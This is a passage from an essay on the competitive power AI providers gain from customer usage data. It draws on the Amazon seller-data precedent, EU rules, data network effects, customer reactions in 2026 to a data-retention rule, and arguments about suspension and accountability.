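Anthropic could have spotted this opportunity without private data. GitHub had been selling Copilot since 2022, and the press had covered Cursor's rapid growth. Anthropic had also published the results of its chat analysis about two months before the launch, where any rival could read them. Private records could have helped with narrower questions, such as what heavy users would pay and where long coding sessions tended to fail. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic used them that way.

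Anthropic had power over Windsurf because it supplied Claude models, and it would have had the same power without keeping any usage records. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to the models with less than five days' notice, acting on press reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf got its access back after Cognition bought it that July.

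A few weeks later, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude. According to *Wired*, Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools, which its terms don't allow competitors to do. Anthropic didn't explain how it knew, but it could probably have seen this in its account records.

No public case shows OpenAI or Anthropic using a customer's private data to build a rival product. Reuters mentions a claim that OpenAI may have trained on users' data to help solve a mathematics problem, but that claim is about training rather than a rival product, and Reuters gives no evidence for it. Customers' fears are still reasonable. Some executives told Forlini that they worry about their "secret sauce" reaching competitors, or about the AI companies becoming competitors themselves. AI companies have already become competitors in coding, and a provider can do this without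 breaking any promise about data.

### Amazon and its sellers

Online marketplaces offer the closest precedent. Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of other companies in its online shop. In April 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon staff had studied sales data for a car-boot organiser made by a small company, and that Amazon later launched similar products under its own brand. Amazon's policy barred staff from using a single seller's data but allowed them to use totals for several sellers, and in this case one seller had made nearly all the sales in the total.

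The European Commission told Amazon in November 2020 that, in its preliminary view, using sellers' private data in Amazon's own retail decisions distorted competition. Amazon disagreed, but it made binding commitments in December 2022, and the Commission closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon agreed not to use private data about independent sellers, or data derived from their activity, to compete with them. This covers both individual and aggregate data, whether employees or automated tools use it. An independent trustee monitors the commitment, which lasts five years.

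Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act sets a similar rule for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the Commission designates under the Act. They may not compete with their business users by using non-public data those users generate on the platform. This expressly includes aggregated data and anything a gatekeeper can infer from the users' commercial activity. If a provider had to follow that rule, it could not use the insurer's request volumes to plan a rival product, even though its contract probably allows it to. But the Act's list of services, as adopted in 2022, includes cloud computing and virtual assistants and doesn't mention AI models. A provider would come under the rule only if the Commission designated it for a listed service.

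The Amazon precedent applies only partly to AI providers. Amazon could see a seller's price, revenue and stock for a finished product, and could order the same product from a factory. An AI provider with access to prompts might see in detail how the insurer's claims tool works, but not what the insurer earns from it or how it won its policyholders.

Public information can also reveal much about which products are worth selling on Amazon. In a 2018 study, the economists Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu tracked more than 160,000 products offered there by outside sellers. Within ten months Amazon had begun selling about 3% of them itself, and it was more likely to enter where products were already popular and well rated. The researchers used information from Amazon's public pages, so a rival shop could have drawn up much the same list of targets. Private data helps most with what those pages don't show,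 such as exact sales. Buyers gained from cheaper shipping when Amazon entered, but the affected sellers were discouraged from expanding on the site, and sellers can lose out in this way whether or not the platform has looked at their private data.

### When data turns into a lasting advantage

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model firms that improve their products with customer data. If a firm uses each customer's data to improve the product for everyone, having more customers gives it a better product, which attracts still more customers. If the data improves the product only for the customer who supplied it, that customer becomes less willing to switch. In both cases, the advantage depends on how soon additional data stops helping and how much data each firm starts with.

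More data soon adds little to a provider's market knowledge about common uses. Suppose 2% of business requests concern sales emails. A provider that samples 10,000 requests will typically estimate that share to within about 0.14 percentage points. Sampling a million requests narrows the error to about 0.014 points, which would hardly change a decision about what to build. A small provider can therefore learn almost as much about popular uses as a large one.

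A provider's size matters most for detecting rare uses. If one request in a million concerns a new way to detect insurance fraud, a provider with a million requests a month will see it about once a month and dismiss it as noise. A provider with 100 million will see it about 100 times and may notice a pattern. This helps large providers spot new products early, when the customers who invented them most want to keep them secret.

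That advantage may not last long, because rivals can copy a product once it is on sale. OpenAI released a command-line coding assistant, Codex CLI, in April 2025, less than two months after Claude Code appeared. A saved conversation history or a model tuned to one customer's work is harder to copy, so learning about a single customer may give the provider a more lasting hold on that customer.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied a related advantage one level up the supply chain, where AI developers are the customers. Its staff report of January 2025 examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies, which also develop their own AI models, had invested more than $20 billion in these deals. FTC staff warned that the partnerships could give them sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't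 get, and could make it costlier for the AI developers to switch clouds. The report described risks and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The information it discussed came largely through negotiated rights, so the report offers only indirect support for worries about usage logs.

### How customers reacted in 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models tested whether customers could leave. On 10 June 2026, the day after the rule took effect with the launch of Claude Fable 5, Babu reported for Reuters that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers, who were worried about customer data and confidential information, examined the new terms. Okemwa described the ban as temporary in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (2026). Microsoft still offered the model to its own customers as an optional preview in its 365 Copilot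 assistant, but warned them in its support notes that the developer of such models, not Microsoft, controls how the data is stored.

Other companies divided their work by sensitivity. According to *輝達對Anthropic踩煞車！限制Claude碰敏感業務 Palantir、國防巨頭也出手* (黃, 2026), the chipmaker Nvidia kept using Fable for open-source software, whose code is public anyway, and used its own Nemotron models for tasks such as monitoring its supply chain. Reuters reported that Booz Allen Hamilton, a US defence contractor, had barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and the companies didn't immediately comment.

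Before offering Anthropic's models through its own software, Palantir pressed for a guarantee of zero data retention that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Customers had already seen that Anthropic can override an ordinary zero-retention agreement by classifying a model as a Covered Model.

On 1 September, 12 weeks after the rule began, Anthropic announced that customers could avoid it by using the safeguards system that keeps monitoring data in their own cloud. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, had predicted a change because Anthropic would "see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic also cut the cost of typical work on the new model by an estimated 25%, under pressure from open models and rivals that were lowering their prices. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic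 Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, concludes that business customers are beginning to influence how AI companies design their safety systems.

The reversal is the best evidence against the claim that customers are trapped, but that evidence is stronger for large customers than for small ones. Nvidia and Microsoft develop models themselves, and Anthropic consulted more than 100 businesses, including the largest US banks, before it changed course. A small claims-handling firm had no such influence, although it benefited from theirs. Customers could also switch to OpenAI, which still offered zero retention. If both companies had adopted the same rule, customers would have had to accept it or use a weaker model. The new system wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it, so customers who didn't qualify for the temporary exemption had to wait.

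Moving to open models gives a company more control but also more work. Rob Gregory, the security chief at the cybersecurity firm Optiv, told Forlini that a company doing this is "trading control for responsibility". The open models may also be less capable in areas such as coding and financial analysis.

Contracts can add to the cost of leaving. Suppose the insurer promised to spend $500,000 with OpenAI in a year and wants to stop after spending $120,000. Under the May 2025 agreement, it can't cancel the commitment. If the agreement ends early, the remaining $380,000 becomes due immediately, unless the insurer ended it because of OpenAI's breach. OpenAI would also delete the insurer's content within 30 days. This protects privacy, but the insurer must first copy any saved conversations it needs.

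The insurer can make leaving easier by keeping its own copies of conversations and a set of typical tasks with correct answers. It could then test another provider's model in a few days. Leaving is harder for a company like Cursor, whose users expect the best models. If Cursor dropped Claude, some of its users might move to Claude Code, so Anthropic would gain from Cursor's departure. Cursor has responded partly by building its own models.

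### Power over people who aren't customers

Usage records also show how work is changing, often before official statistics do. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* points out that governments have to make decisions about employment and education without the most informative data, which AI companies hold. Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers only partly filled this gap, because it covered consumer accounts and left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, whose traffic would show most directly which tasks businesses are automating.

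Anthropic reports that sales outreach and trading have doubled their share of its business traffic, but no outsider can check the figure. A national statistics office also keeps individual answers secret, but it publishes its methods and normally has no products to sell in the markets it measures. An AI company may want to influence a debate about jobs or regulation, and it can choose which findings to publish and when. Anthropic publishes far more than it has to, and its unchecked figures may be right, but lawmakers who use them are relying on a company whose business their decisions will affect.

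Providers can also suspend customers' access. OpenAI may suspend a business customer for breaking its policies or to stop a "security emergency", which includes use that could reasonably expose OpenAI to legal liability. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but can skip notice when necessary. It also promises to keep a suspension as narrow as it reasonably can and to help restore service once the customer has fixed the problem. Anthropic's contract lets it suspend access without liability, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. If a mistaken flag took the insurer's claims assistant offline, the insurer would probably bear the cost of the delay.

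How well an accused customer can respond depends on who has the evidence. If the provider flagged a prompt, an insurer with its own logs can find the prompt and explain it. If the provider linked several accounts through payment details and the timing of requests, the insurer can't see the other accounts, so it can't show that the link is wrong. A person on a consumer plan is in an even weaker position, with no negotiated contract and usually no legal team. As the invented example of flagged accounts showed, even a careful threshold can select nearly as many innocent accounts as malicious ones.

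Providers can limit access in milder ways too. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic can send it to an older, weaker model and tell the user. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Forrester observed that customers depend on this control but don't operate it, and that Anthropic alone decides how sensitive it is. The insurer's security team, which asks about cybersecurity all day, would trigger it far more often than the average user.

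### Why some visibility makes providers accountable

Other people can use the same records to hold a provider responsible. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Canadian government could ask why OpenAI hadn't warned the police, because OpenAI's staff had read the suspect's messages months earlier. If OpenAI had kept nothing, it could truthfully have answered that it didn't know. If a society wants to hold AI companies responsible for fraud and violence carried out with their models, it has to let them see enough to notice it. Customers also benefit when a provider notices someone using their stolen API keys.

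This is a strong argument for letting safety staff examine records, but not for letting product managers use them. Providers already partly separate the two uses. Anthropic, for example, reserves the records it keeps under the 30-day rule for safety work. But Anthropic also keeps the logs of who opens those records, so outsiders have to trust its account of what the logs contain.

A stronger arrangement could be modeled on Amazon's commitments. A provider could promise not to use metadata or derived data to compete with its customers, and pay an independent trustee to check. The trustee could read the access logs to see whether anyone planning new products had opened the insurer's records. General knowledge would be much harder to police. If an ordinary sales chart shows that insurance traffic has tripled, everyone who sees it learns that insurers are finding something useful, without opening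 a customer's file.
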